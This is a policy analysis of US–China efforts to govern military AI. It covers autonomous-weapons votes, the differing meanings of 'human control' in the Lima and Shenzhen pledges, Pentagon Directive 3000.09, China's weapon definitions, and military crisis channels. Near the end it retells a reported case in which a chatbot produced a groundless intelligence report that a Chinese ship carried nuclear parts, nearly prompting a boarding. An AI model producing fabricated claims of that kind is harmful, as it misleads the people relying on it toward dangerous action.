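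Dawn reported that only 35 of the 85 countries at the A Coruña summit signed the declaration there. The text had 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, and sharing information about national oversight "where consistent with national security". More countries joined later, and *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists 45. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, compares this with more than 60 for the Seoul text and doubts that there will be another summit. The principles were mild and non-binding, so it is hard to explain the refusals by any burden on the US or Chinese military.

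The United Nations has dealt mainly with autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a further order from a person. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to create a new forum for discussing them, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024). In November 2025 the Assembly's disarmament committee went further, voting 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions, to call on states to complete the elements of an agreement with a view to negotiating one, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). In the following year's vote, 163 states were in favor, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

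The United States supported the 2024 resolution but opposed the 2025 one. China had abstained on the Assembly's first resolution on the subject, in 2023. In late 2025 the United States and Russia also opposed a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, which more than 110 states voted for. Like China in Seoul, the United States has been willing to affirm human control over nuclear weapons in its own words, but not to let other states define what that requires.

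Negotiations on a treaty would probably take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. Its members decide by consensus, so any one country can block a decision. Before their conference in Geneva in November 2026, Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries proposed starting negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons. The members agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without saying that it would be binding (Newsday, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). Activists blamed Russia and the United States, and CNA's article of the same title (2026) also attributed the weaker text to opposition from large arms producers, including those two countries.

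China has been more supportive of a ban in principle. But in a paper it submitted to the convention's members in 2022, it defined "unacceptable" autonomous weapons so narrowly that a ban would barely restrict it. To meet the definition, a weapon would have to be impossible to switch off once started, among other conditions, and few armies would want such a weapon.

### How much to ask for

American specialists draw different lessons from this. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* takes the narrowest position, favoring continuous talks and voluntary norms but opposing signing anything. It warns that finance officials, who are used to producing results for a summit, may negotiate binding commitments and metrics that slow American AI while China ignores them. It does support crisis channels, and even a gradual consensus about military systems, because neither would constrain what American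 companies build.

MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for the Brookings Institution in July 2026, also reject bargaining. They want government experts to meet regularly and compare how they test models and reduce risks. Their short list of risks includes cyberattacks, help with making biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could damage critical infrastructure. They borrow the idea of "parallel" action from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Each country would adopt a safety measure because it finds the measure useful, without waiting for the other to do the same. Sheehan thinks binding agreements "with real teeth" are probably not possible now.

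This avoids the verification problem, since neither side has promised anything. It also leaves out much of what could go wrong between two militaries. If American engineers improve a boat's software after talking to Chinese engineers, both navies are safer. But engineers can't determine by comparing tests when a captain should fire on an approaching boat, and good laboratories in both countries won't make either captain hold back. Lonergan's approach addresses this problem more directly, because confidence-building measures deal with how each side interprets the other's actions.

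The industry analyst Paul Triolo proposes going further. As MacCarthy and Schonander describe his proposal, the two governments would set up a crisis mechanism and define red lines for several dangers, including AI-enabled cyber operations, the theft of models and "autonomous military escalation". MacCarthy and Schonander think this is more than the next phase of talks can achieve, and that red lines should wait until the two sides have restored some trust. A red line on autonomous escalation would also be hard to apply, because a government that saw its ship under fire would know that the other side had escalated, but not whether a machine had done it. The red line would be useful only if the two governments also had an incident channel.

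Chinese scholars have similar disagreements. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Xiao, of Tsinghua University, argues that competition can coexist with selective cooperation, and wants the two countries to define and recognize each other's red lines on national security. Another scholar, cited in an aisafetychina account of Chinese views, calls a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and proposes narrower work, such as joint or parallel exercises on AI risks and talks about terminology. Exercises seem especially promising for the two militaries, because officers can practice responding to a fictional accident without describing a real weapon.

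In a proposal for CNAS, Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler make the strongest case for putting military AI first. They call it "the most tractable issue" on the AI agenda because both governments want to avoid unintended escalation, while they disagree about dissidents, markets and much else. They want the two presidents to reaffirm human control of nuclear weapons and then have experts work out what that means in practice. They would also extend the talks to conventional weapons and to what should happen when an AI system attacks the wrong computer network or one country's drone ship collides with another's. The talks might later lead to norms.

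Stokes and Remler expect two objections. The first is that talks encourage accommodation. They reply that a government can use talks to deliver warnings as well as concessions. The second is that the United States would keep its word and China would not. They concede that China's record is poor, citing a 2015 agreement on cybersecurity, but argue that American diplomats would be promoting rules that American forces already follow. That argument applies only if the rules stay close to existing American policy, so it would not cover a new limit. China has also already declined to endorse the framework they want to build on.

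RealClearWire's *The Summit Trump Should Schedule After Beijing* (2026) makes the most demanding proposal. It urges Trump to put a pledge in writing and make it verifiable, with the rigor negotiators once applied to counting warheads, and then to work on shared testing standards and red lines for AI in battle management. It cites the SALT talks as proof that rivals can reach agreement without trusting each other. But SALT negotiators could use satellites to check compliance, and nobody has an equivalent for battle-management software.

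McGuire eventually wants constraints on both countries' AI, but thinks an effective agreement is unattainable while China believes it can catch up. McGuire proposes tightening export controls until the American lead grows from about eight months to 18 or 24, while confining dialogue to safety. China would then fear American capabilities and have reason to accept limits that also bound the United States. MacCarthy and Schonander misread this position when they present McGuire as wanting the dialogue to produce the constraints.

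McGuire expects China to comply once American models are superior, because they would help Washington detect cheating, but does not explain how they would do this when any agreement today would be impossible to verify. A country that felt it was falling far behind might also keep its military AI more secret, or accept more risk in using it. McGuire may still be right about the present, since nothing the two governments have agreed on so far forces either to give up a capability it wanted.

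Asia Society expects the talks to produce several layers of contact and some narrow confidence-building measures over at least a year or two, beginning with cybersecurity and the misuse of biology. It keeps its expectations low partly because officials with authority in both countries cannot test advanced models, and the people who can test them have little authority. The main American testing center, for example, relies on voluntary arrangements with companies and cannot stop the release of a model. An agreement with checks would need an institution on each side that could carry them out.

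McGuire also predicts that nuclear use will probably be "a class of one", the only military decision from which both countries would willingly exclude AI. McGuire wrote this before the Beijing summit. Six months later Bessent reported that Trump and Xi wanted humans to take part in military decisions generally, which sounds like a much wider commitment. But a human can take part in a decision while AI does most of the work, so the two governments may have widened the pledge without giving up any of the advantages McGuire had in mind.

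## What "human control" commits each side to

The firmest of these pledges came in Lima in November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments published the pledge, which is one sentence long. The two leaders also said they would develop military AI prudently and responsibly, but that pledge is weaker because every government believes it already does so.

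Even specialists paraphrase the Lima sentence loosely. In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, Sun (2026), who works at Tsinghua University and wants to build on the pledge, describes it as a principle that nuclear weapons are "always under human control". This wording is broader than the presidents' pledge. They mentioned only the decision to use nuclear weapons, while human control of the weapons could also cover their warning systems, communications and guidance.

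### Two accounts of Shenzhen

The two governments have apparently published no joint wording for the Shenzhen meeting of November 19, 2026. The American version comes from Bessent, who described the agreement three different ways in one television interview, AsiaOne reported. He said that humans should be "involved in any military decisions that SI makes", that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

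The promise about "any" decision would apply to a ship's gun that picks out an incoming missile and fires at it, while the promise about launching a major operation would cover only the decision to start one, leaving machines free to make thousands of smaller choices once it was under way. Nobody has said what counts as major. Sinking one patrol ship might seem major to the country that lost it and minor to the other. Requiring humans to be "involved" in a decision is also weaker than requiring them to be "in control" of it.

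The Chinese readout, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump"), by Xinhua reporters Yang and Wang (2026), does not confirm Bessent's account. It sets out Xi's remarks, then Trump's, then what the two agreed. In his remarks, Xi says that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more, guard against the safety risks of AI, and ensure that it always remains under human control. The paragraph on what both leaders agreed mentions only a plan of action for a "constructive" and stable relationship. The text never mentions armed forces in connection with AI.

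The readout uses the American term "super intelligence" (超级智能) when it reports Trump's hope for more cooperation, but it uses "artificial intelligence" (人工智能) in Xi's own remarks. The four Chinese officials it names as present are party and government figures, including Foreign Minister Wang Yi and Vice Premier He Lifeng, and none is a serving military officer.

Trump gave a third account. After returning to Washington, he told reporters that he and Xi had agreed to draw up AI safety rules together, according to *特朗普表示与习近平主席就制定人工智能领域的共同安全措施达成一致* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. The report includes no military detail.

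All three accounts could be honest. Trump may have raised autonomous weapons and Xi may have answered with a general sentence about human control, which Bessent took as agreement. Or Xi may have agreed to exactly what Bessent described, and Beijing left it out of its account because nobody had yet worked out what it would mean for the PLA. In either case, China's public commitment from Shenzhen is Xi's general sentence. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

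### The steps of a nuclear decision

The Lima sentence is more precise, but it covers only a small part of what happens before a nuclear weapon is used. The table follows the American procedure. China has published much less about its own, though it must go through similar steps.

| Step | What happens | Does the Lima wording require a human? |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Satellites detect the heat of a launch and radars track the missiles | No |
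| Warning | Officers judge whether the attack is real and report how confident they are | No |
| Options | Commanders offer the leader a choice of responses | No |
| Order | The leader decides and proves his or her identity with a code | Yes |
| Launch | Crews check that the order is genuine and fire | Unclear |

The launch step is unclear because a machine could take part in it in two ways. If it fired without an order, it would have made the decision itself, which the Lima wording rules out. The other way is to replace the crew. In an American launch control center, two officers have to act together to fire. If a machine replaced a crew like this and fired only after the president's order, a human would still have made the decision, but the last people who could notice that something was wrong would be gone.

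The earlier steps matter because the leader has little time to decide. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to fly between the two countries, and an American president might have less than ten minutes to respond. By then, other people and machines have determined most of what the president believes about the attack. A president who personally gave the order because of a false warning, choosing from options drawn up by software, would still have fully kept the Lima pledge.

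The United States had already set itself a wider rule. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision on nuclear weapons. Britain and France joined the United States in a similar statement that year. This wording covers the warning and the launch as well as the order, and it is nearly the same as the wording China rejected in Seoul.

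China may have had a practical reason to reject that wording. According to the Pentagon's annual reports on the PLA, China is building the satellites, radars and procedures to launch its missiles after it detects an attack but before the first warhead lands. Such a force has to judge warnings within minutes, and fast software helps. The Americans want AI in these steps too. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said in October 2024 that AI would improve nuclear decision-making but must never make the decisions. Even the wider formula permits AI to assist in this way, as long as a human stays involved at each critical point.

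### The American standard: appropriate human judgment

For conventional weapons, the main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. Both kinds must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ..."

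The directive is more permissive than many people assume. It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed this out before the 2023 revision, which changed neither point. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development begins and again before units receive them.

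"Appropriate" is deliberately broad. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* quotes a 2018 American government paper that calls it "a flexible term", because no single level of judgment suits every situation. The 2018 paper also explains that the directive refers to judgment and not control because a commander exercises judgment by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and does not have to steer it afterwards. American diplomats have long resisted "human control" as a standard for conventional weapons for this reason. Bessent's phrase about human involvement is much closer to American policy than Xi's about human control.

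The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* excludes cyber capabilities, mines, unarmed vehicles and autonomous systems that are not weapons. If the American patrol boat in the South China Sea carried no weapon, the directive would not apply to it, even though the boat could start a fight. The directive also sets no rules for software that only proposes targets, such as Maven. It does apply to the officer who acts on the proposal, because anyone who authorizes the use of a covered weapon must do so with "appropriate care" and within the law of war, according to a summary by the Department of War.

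This standard may soon change. On June 5, 2026, Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, to speed up the adoption of AI. It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The deadline passed in early September, but by early December the department had apparently not published a new version, so other governments still have only the 2023 text.

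The administration says the memorandum protects human authority. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) promises clear lines of accountability and systems that are "robust, steerable, controllable". Commanders at every level remain personally responsible, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). But accountability applies after a strike, so an officer can be fully accountable for an attack they had no time to consider.

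Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after Trump signed the memorandum, worried that a hasty update could shorten testing or limit commanders' ability to exercise judgment. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defense bill for 2027 would put "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The department could not then drop the phrase on its own, though it would keep much of its freedom to decide what is appropriate.

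The Pentagon has also refused to let a supplier set a stricter limit. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September. Three months earlier, in NSPM-11, Trump had ordered officials to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policy.

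A government can reasonably hold that its own rules, not a company's contract, should govern its weapons, so the refusal does not prove that the Pentagon wants weapons without human judgment. But the refusal does make the Pentagon's own rules the main limit, and the president has ordered the Pentagon to rewrite them. An analysis from China's Fudan University concludes that the annual reviews leave the United States room to adjust its arrangements for human oversight and command responsibility.

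### The Chinese standard: a weapon that people can stop

China set out its own definition in papers to the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The 2018 paper listed five basic characteristics of lethal autonomous weapons:

- **Lethality:** the weapon carries enough force to kill.
- **Autonomy:** no human intervenes or exercises control at any point in the task.
- **Impossibility of termination:** once the weapon has started, nobody can stop it.
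- **Indiscriminate effect:** it kills and injures regardless of conditions, circumstances or targets.
- **Evolution:** it learns from its surroundings and extends its abilities beyond what people expected.

The paper also described terms such as "meaningful human control" and "human judgment" as too general and in need of clearer definition. This is a fair criticism of the American directive, and it now applies equally to Xi's sentence in Shenzhen.

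In 2022 China kept the five characteristics but used them to define "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it would ban. It also described "acceptable" ones, which may be highly autonomous but are always under human control. People must be able to suspend these weapons at any time, and the weapons must comply with the law of war.

A weapon apparently has to have all five characteristics to count as unacceptable, so an off switch would take almost any weapon out of that category. The paper is also the best available clue to what Xi meant in Shenzhen, where he used nearly the same phrase. If the phrase means the same thing in both places, it commits China to keeping the ability to stop a weapon, but not to having a person choose each target. But Xi was speaking of AI in general, possibly with civilian systems in mind, and nobody outside the leadership can be sure that he was drawing on a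 paper for arms-control diplomats.

The American directive sets rules for the Pentagon's own engineers and commanders, while the Chinese paper proposes what a treaty should forbid, so the two are not directly comparable, even though the Chinese definition looks much weaker. American treaty proposals have also been modest. One that the United States and several allies submitted to the same forum would mainly forbid weapons that the law of war already rules out. A fair comparison would need the PLA's own rules on autonomous weapons, but China has published nothing comparable to Directive 3000.09.

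Even when both sides use the same English words, they could agree on a sentence and still differ over what it forbids. To a Chinese diplomat, "human control" can mean that someone is able to stop the weapon, while an American official is more likely to think of the commander's judgment before the weapon is released. Just Security's *The Pentagon's autonomous weapons definitions don't need an overhaul* finds a similar problem within the American debate, where "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning and people routinely confuse supervised, semi-autonomous and fully autonomous systems.

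### Four hard cases

Suppose satellites detect several hot spots over the Pacific and a program classifies them as missile launches with 97% confidence. An officer has two minutes to decide whether to pass the warning on. The Lima pledge does not apply, because nobody has yet decided to use a nuclear weapon. Directive 3000.09 and the Chinese papers do not apply either, because the program is not a weapon. Bessent's version might apply if a classification counts as a military decision.

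In June 1980, a faulty computer chip made American warning displays show hundreds of incoming Soviet missiles. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found that they had detected nothing, and stood down the alert. They could do this because they could still see the original data separately from the display. An officer who sees only the program's label has nothing to check it against, and people are inclined to trust such labels. The incident suggests that, for this case, a rule that officers must be able to see the underlying data would be more useful than a promise that a human is involved.

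In April 2024 the magazine *+972* reported that Israeli officers had spent about 20 seconds on each target an AI system proposed in Gaza. The Israeli military replied that its analysts examine targets independently. At that rate, one officer could approve 180 targets an hour, and a human would still have taken part in every decision.

The existing standards do little to ensure that an officer assesses a target proposed by software before approving it. Once the officer has approved the target, the missile that strikes it is only semi-autonomous in American terms, and China's definition of an unacceptable weapon covers only weapons that operate without any human intervention. A minimum time per target would not solve the problem either, since an officer can spend two minutes looking at a screen without learning anything new. More revealing measures would be how often officers reject the software's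 proposals and whether they have any information from other sources. Each military could collect such figures on its own officers, though neither is likely to share them with the other.

**A drone swarm after launch.** A commander sends 100 drones to attack landing ships in a defined stretch of water. Ten minutes later the enemy jams the radio link, and each drone continues on its own. By Bessent's account of Shenzhen, this is probably acceptable because a human launched the attack. The American directive also permits it, but only if the drones have passed the senior reviews and stay within the time and area the commander intended. If they cannot stay within those limits, they must break off or request instructions from an operator, and the jammed link leaves only the first option.

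The drones fall into a gap between the Chinese paper's categories of acceptable and unacceptable weapons. They are not acceptable, because humans cannot always suspend them. But they attack only landing ships, and a human chose the area, so they lack some of the five characteristics of an unacceptable weapon. Armies are likely to use this gap, because jamming is one of the main reasons to give a drone autonomy, as both sides in the war in Ukraine have found.

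Such attacks may soon be routine. The Pentagon plans to bring its scattered drone programs under a new Autonomous Warfare Command, due to begin operating by October 1, 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A memo of November 30, eleven days after the Shenzhen meeting, describes the command's mission as building affordable uncrewed forces on a large scale. As a military sends more drones at once, its operators can follow each one less closely, so human control depends more on the limits a commander sets before launch.

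**Automatic ship defense.** A supersonic missile flying just above the waves may appear on a ship's radar only 15 miles away. At three times the speed of sound, it arrives in about 25 seconds. Many warships therefore carry guns with an automatic mode that detects, tracks and fires at incoming missiles by itself, while a sailor watches and can switch it off. The American Phalanx works this way, and Chinese warships carry similar weapons.

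Neither navy will give up these systems, so Bessent's phrase about "any military decisions" has to allow a system to fire without a human approving each shot, as long as a person turned it on and can turn it off. But this reading also permits a swarm that its commander switched on and could recall only until the jamming began.

The American directive separates the two cases by what the weapon may attack and where. Most offensive autonomous weapons need the senior reviews, but a supervised system that defends a crewed ship against sudden attack by firing at objects, not people, does not. The 2023 revision also exempted supervised systems that defend uncrewed vessels, which makes the distinction harder to maintain. An uncrewed boat that fires automatically to protect itself is defending property, but the people on an approaching ship may not see its fire as defensive. If the two governments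 want the Shenzhen pledge to affect encounters between their navies at sea, they will have to agree on a similar distinction.

### Are vague pledges worth having?

Skeptics have a good case on this evidence. The Lima sentence, Xi's sentence and the looser readings of Bessent's account would all allow almost everything the two militaries are publicly known to be building. A pledge that allows what both sides already plan does not restrain them, and in practice neither side could prove that the other had broken it.

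A vague pledge can also do harm. Suppose American officials believe that China made the promise Bessent described, and a Chinese swarm later attacks a ship after losing contact with its operators. Washington would accuse Beijing of breaking its word, and Beijing could truthfully reply that it had never published such a promise. The two governments would then be arguing about bad faith as well as the attack, whereas without a pledge they would at least have known that they disagreed.

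The main reply comes from Sun, who calls the Lima consensus "a solid foundation" for the next stage of cooperation. Because both presidents have endorsed the principle, diplomats do not have to argue for it again and can discuss what it requires. The endorsement may also have some effect inside each government. A PLA officer who wants a human check on a new warning system is in a stronger position if Xi has publicly said that AI must stay under human control, because Chinese officials are expected to carry out the leader's words.

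Cold War history offers some support for making vague statements. In 1985 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The declaration limited no weapons, but two years later they signed a treaty that eliminated a whole class of missiles, and in 2022 the five main nuclear powers, including China, endorsed the same words. The declaration alone did not cause the treaty, which also needed a change in Soviet policy and years of detailed negotiation. This history is evidence that a vague statement can survive and be useful later, but weaker evidence that it produces results by itself.

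If Lima is a foundation, later statements should make it more specific, but they have not. Two years on, the two governments have apparently not said which steps of a nuclear decision it covers. Shenzhen extended the idea of human control to more kinds of AI without defining it more clearly, and only one side has described that extension as a commitment about military operations.

Sun proposes making the Lima principle broader and more detailed. One way to broaden it is to persuade Britain, France and Russia to adopt it. Britain and France already endorsed a stronger version in 2022, so the main gain would be Russia's agreement. The other way is to extend the principle to non-nuclear weapons with a strong deterrent effect. Sun doesn't specify which weapons, and suggests that unofficial talks begin to draw up a list. Those talks would be difficult, since each side would probably want the other's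 best weapons on the list and its own left off.

Making the principle more detailed looks more promising. Sun proposes that the two sides break nuclear systems and conflict scenarios into separate steps, identify the risks at each one, and look for red lines both can accept. Sun considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic and thinks some uses could be beneficial. For the warning step, for instance, each country might state that its officers will compare at least two independent kinds of sensor before reporting an attack. Neither could check the other's compliance, but each would have its own reasons to comply, and the statement would require something more specific than "human control" does.

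Sun's proposal for a step-by-step study of nuclear decisions is in some tension with Sun's warning against rushing into substantive military talks, since such a study is about as substantive as military talks can be. Sun's answer is to let scholars and retired officers do much of the early work. Sun also sees more room for cooperation on civilian AI, whereas Stokes and Remler at CNAS would start with the military questions.

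The two governments have places to take this up. The AI dialogue they created in September is meant to cover the technology's risks as well as its benefits (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The plan of action mentioned in the Chinese readout from Shenzhen would carry more authority, because both leaders have agreed to it. If that plan includes a sentence on autonomous military operations, China will have confirmed Bessent's account in writing.

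## Crisis communication between the two militaries

Even if both governments agreed on what human control means, a machine could still fire at the wrong ship, and the two militaries would then need to talk. Crisis communication is contact between governments or militaries to explain an incident and keep it from escalating. The American and Chinese militaries have set up five arrangements for this since 1998. They use these arrangements fairly often in quiet periods, but during the worst incidents Chinese officials have mostly not taken American calls.

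### Hotlines, consultations and rules of behavior

A hotline connects two offices that have agreed in advance to take each other's messages at any hour. The best-known one links Washington and Moscow. The two governments set it up in 1963, after a crucial letter from the Soviet leader took about twelve hours to reach President Kennedy during the Cuban missile crisis. The line carried text rather than speech so that translators could work carefully and leaders could think before they replied.

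Regular consultations are scheduled meetings where officers review past encounters and try to prevent new ones. Rules of behavior set out how crews should act during an encounter, and a captain can follow them without calling anyone.

These arrangements work at different speeds. A captain can apply a rule in seconds, a hotline call takes minutes at best and often hours, and a consultation has to wait for the next meeting. Only a rule would likely have helped the frigate captain in the South China Sea, who had six minutes to decide.

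| Mechanism | Since | Who uses it | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military Maritime Consultative Agreement | January 1998 | Naval and air officers | Consultation |
| Defense Policy Coordination Talks | 2006 | Pentagon policy officials and PLA officers who handle foreign relations | Consultation |
| Defense Telephone Link | 2008 | Defense ministers and other senior leaders | Hotline |
| Rules of Behavior for Safety of Air and Maritime Encounters | November 2014 | Crews of ships and aircraft | Rules |
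| Crisis communications working group | October 2020 | Officials who plan how the two sides will talk in a crisis | Consultation |

The two defense ministers signed the maritime agreement less than two years after a confrontation over Taiwan, in which China fired missiles into nearby waters and the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups. The agreement only committed the two sides to meet and, unlike the American–Soviet agreement of 1972, gave captains no rules to follow. The two sides have met in most years, and in 2026 they met in Hawaii in May and in Shanghai from November 18 to 20, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). In Shanghai the officers reviewed how each side had applied the 2014 rules over the past year and chose topics for 2027.

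The 2014 rules filled the gap that the maritime agreement had left. They followed an encounter in December 2013, when the American cruiser USS Cowpens had to maneuver sharply to avoid a Chinese naval vessel. Under these non-binding rules, crews should identify themselves, keep a safe distance, and avoid aiming weapons or fire-control radar at each other. In 2015 the two sides added a section on encounters between aircraft.

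Crews have not always followed these rules. In September 2018 a Chinese destroyer came within about 45 yards of USS Decatur near a reef that China occupies. When the United States complained, Beijing replied that the Decatur should not have been there. That is a dispute about sovereignty, which rules of seamanship cannot settle. The rules also depend on someone aboard the other ship being able to answer the radio. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a warship must have a crew under military discipline, so lawyers could argue about whether an uncrewed boat is a warship.

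The defense ministers first used the hotline, a secure telephone link, in April 2008, and in 2015 the two sides agreed on procedures for using it in a crisis. In practice, staff on both sides arrange a time before the principals speak, so neither side can count on reaching the other immediately.

The policy talks deal with the whole military relationship, including the year's schedule of visits and meetings. The working group has a narrower task. It first met by video in October 2020, the same week as the most successful known example of crisis communication between the two militaries. Intelligence reports had suggested that Chinese leaders feared an American attack, so General Mark Milley, then the top American officer, called his Chinese counterpart, General Li Zuocheng, to say that none was coming. Milley called again in January 2021, after the riot at the US Capitol. Both generals took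 part and the message was simple and true, though nobody can prove that the calls prevented anything.

The working group's fourth meeting took place in Washington on November 2 and 3, 2026. The American account, *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (Newsroom America, 2026), calls the group annual, although it has met only four times in six years. Cynthia Carras, the Pentagon's principal director for China, Taiwan and Mongolia, met Senior Colonel Wang Wei of the PLA's Office of International Military Cooperation. They discussed "additional channels" and ways to communicate quickly.

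The Chinese account, in the Ministry of National Defense's *Chinese and U.S. Defense Establishments Maintain Coordination on Dialogues at Different Levels* (2026), reports that the two sides discussed how to carry out what the two presidents had agreed and avoid misunderstanding and miscalculation. It mentions no new channels. Neither account mentions AI, although the presidents had agreed five weeks earlier to set up a channel for AI incidents.

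### Three crises

On April 1, 2001, an American EP-3 surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided about 70 miles from the Chinese island of Hainan, killing the fighter's pilot. The American plane, badly damaged, landed without permission at a military airfield on Hainan, and China held its 24 crew members for 11 days. In the first hours, American diplomats repeatedly called Chinese officials, who did not answer. Each government blamed the other's pilot. Diplomats settled the dispute with an American letter that said "very sorry" twice, for the pilot's death and for the unauthorized landing.

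The maritime agreement was three years old by then, but it provided only for meetings. Officers met under it in September to discuss the collision, five months after the crew had gone home.

The two sides had many more channels in August 2022, but after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, China cancelled the maritime meetings, the policy talks and a planned conversation between regional commanders. Calls from Milley and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin reportedly went unanswered that week, while the PLA was firing ballistic missiles into the waters around Taiwan, although China had not formally closed the telephone link. Most contacts stayed suspended until Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside in November 2023 to restore them, and the maritime meetings resumed the following April.

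During that freeze, on February 4, 2023, an American fighter shot down a large Chinese balloon off South Carolina after it had crossed the United States. Austin immediately asked to speak to the Chinese defense minister, Wei Fenghe, and China refused. Five days later, its defense ministry said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation because it had used force against what China called a civilian airship.

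### Why the calls went unanswered

American officials usually say these silences are deliberate. In their view, Chinese leaders grant military contact as a favor when relations are good and withdraw it to show displeasure. This practice closes the channels when relations are bad, which is when the United States most wants them.

Chinese officers and scholars have offered two other explanations. One is that a PLA officer cannot discuss a serious incident with a foreigner until the party leadership has decided what happened and what China will say about it. The defense ministry, which handles the Chinese end of the telephone link, does not command the forces and may know little in the first hours. An officer who improvises takes a personal risk, and the removal of so many generals must have increased it. An American defense secretary, by contrast, can call before the details are settled.

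The other Chinese explanation is that crisis channels encourage risky behavior. Many of the dangerous encounters happen near China's coast, where American ships and planes gather intelligence or challenge Chinese claims. If good communication makes these operations safer, the United States can carry out more of them. Some Chinese analysts compare crisis channels to a seat belt for a driver who speeds. At a conference in Singapore in June 2023, Li Shangfu, then China's defense minister, suggested that foreign forces could best prevent accidents by staying away.

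These three crises suggest that silence in the first hours comes mostly from the need for clearance, and silence over months mostly from political choice. In 2001, Chinese diplomats started talking once their government had a position, as expected if they had been waiting for clearance. The cancellations of 2022 were a declared punishment. In 2023, the Chinese defense ministry refused a call and published a political reason, which a need for clearance does not explain.

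The seat-belt argument is harder to test. American forces kept operating near China during the freeze, so withholding communication did not drive them away. The Pentagon also counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade. That count comes from only one side, and it does not prove that the freeze caused the intercepts. But if Chinese leaders hoped that greater danger would make the United States more cautious, there is little sign that it did. They may still reasonably believe that a channel that makes American patrols safer mainly benefits the United States.

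China was more receptive to crisis communication in late 2026. Global Times reported that Xi called for crisis communication and prevention mechanisms to reduce misjudgments at a three-way summit with Trump and Russia's president in Shenzhen on November 19. A Chinese officer who wants to answer a call can now cite Xi's words. The channels have not had a harder test, such as a visit to Taiwan or a large arms sale, since they were revived.

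### The September 2026 agreement on AI incidents

In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to add a channel specifically for AI. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are nearly identical apart from the name of the technology. The two countries establish a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and agree to set up "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The next exchange is due "by November 2026" in the American text and in November in the Chinese one. The first had already taken place in September, as part of the trade talks.

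Both governments had reasons to want this. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told ThePrint before the September talks that each wanted to make sure it could manage a cross-border crisis, and that Chinese officials worried about weak American regulation of the most advanced models. *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) ("What exactly did China and the US discuss about AI?"), a commentary published on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, suggests another reason, retelling a CNN report of September 18 about an incident that spring, during the conflict with Iran.

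According to four sources cited by CNN, analysts at US Special Operations Command used an AI chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft took off and special forces assembled to board the ship. At the last moment, a senior analyst reread the report and found it had no basis, and the military called off the operation. The Pentagon declined to comment, and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said they knew nothing about it.

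Huxiu points out that the trade negotiators met two days after the story appeared and that the two governments announced the channel six days after that, but it has no other evidence that the ship led to the channel. The presidents had already agreed in May to open an AI dialogue, and neither government has connected the channel with the ship. If the report is accurate, a person who checked the evidence prevented the boarding, and a channel would not have helped. The American officers believed the chatbot, so they had no malfunction to report, and a call to ask about the cargo would have warned the ship they meant to surprise.

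The published texts on the US–China AI channel leave out almost everything an operator would need. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union listed the cities on the cable route between Washington and Moscow, and made each government responsible for delivering messages promptly to its own leader. The United States and China have published nothing comparable for the AI channel.

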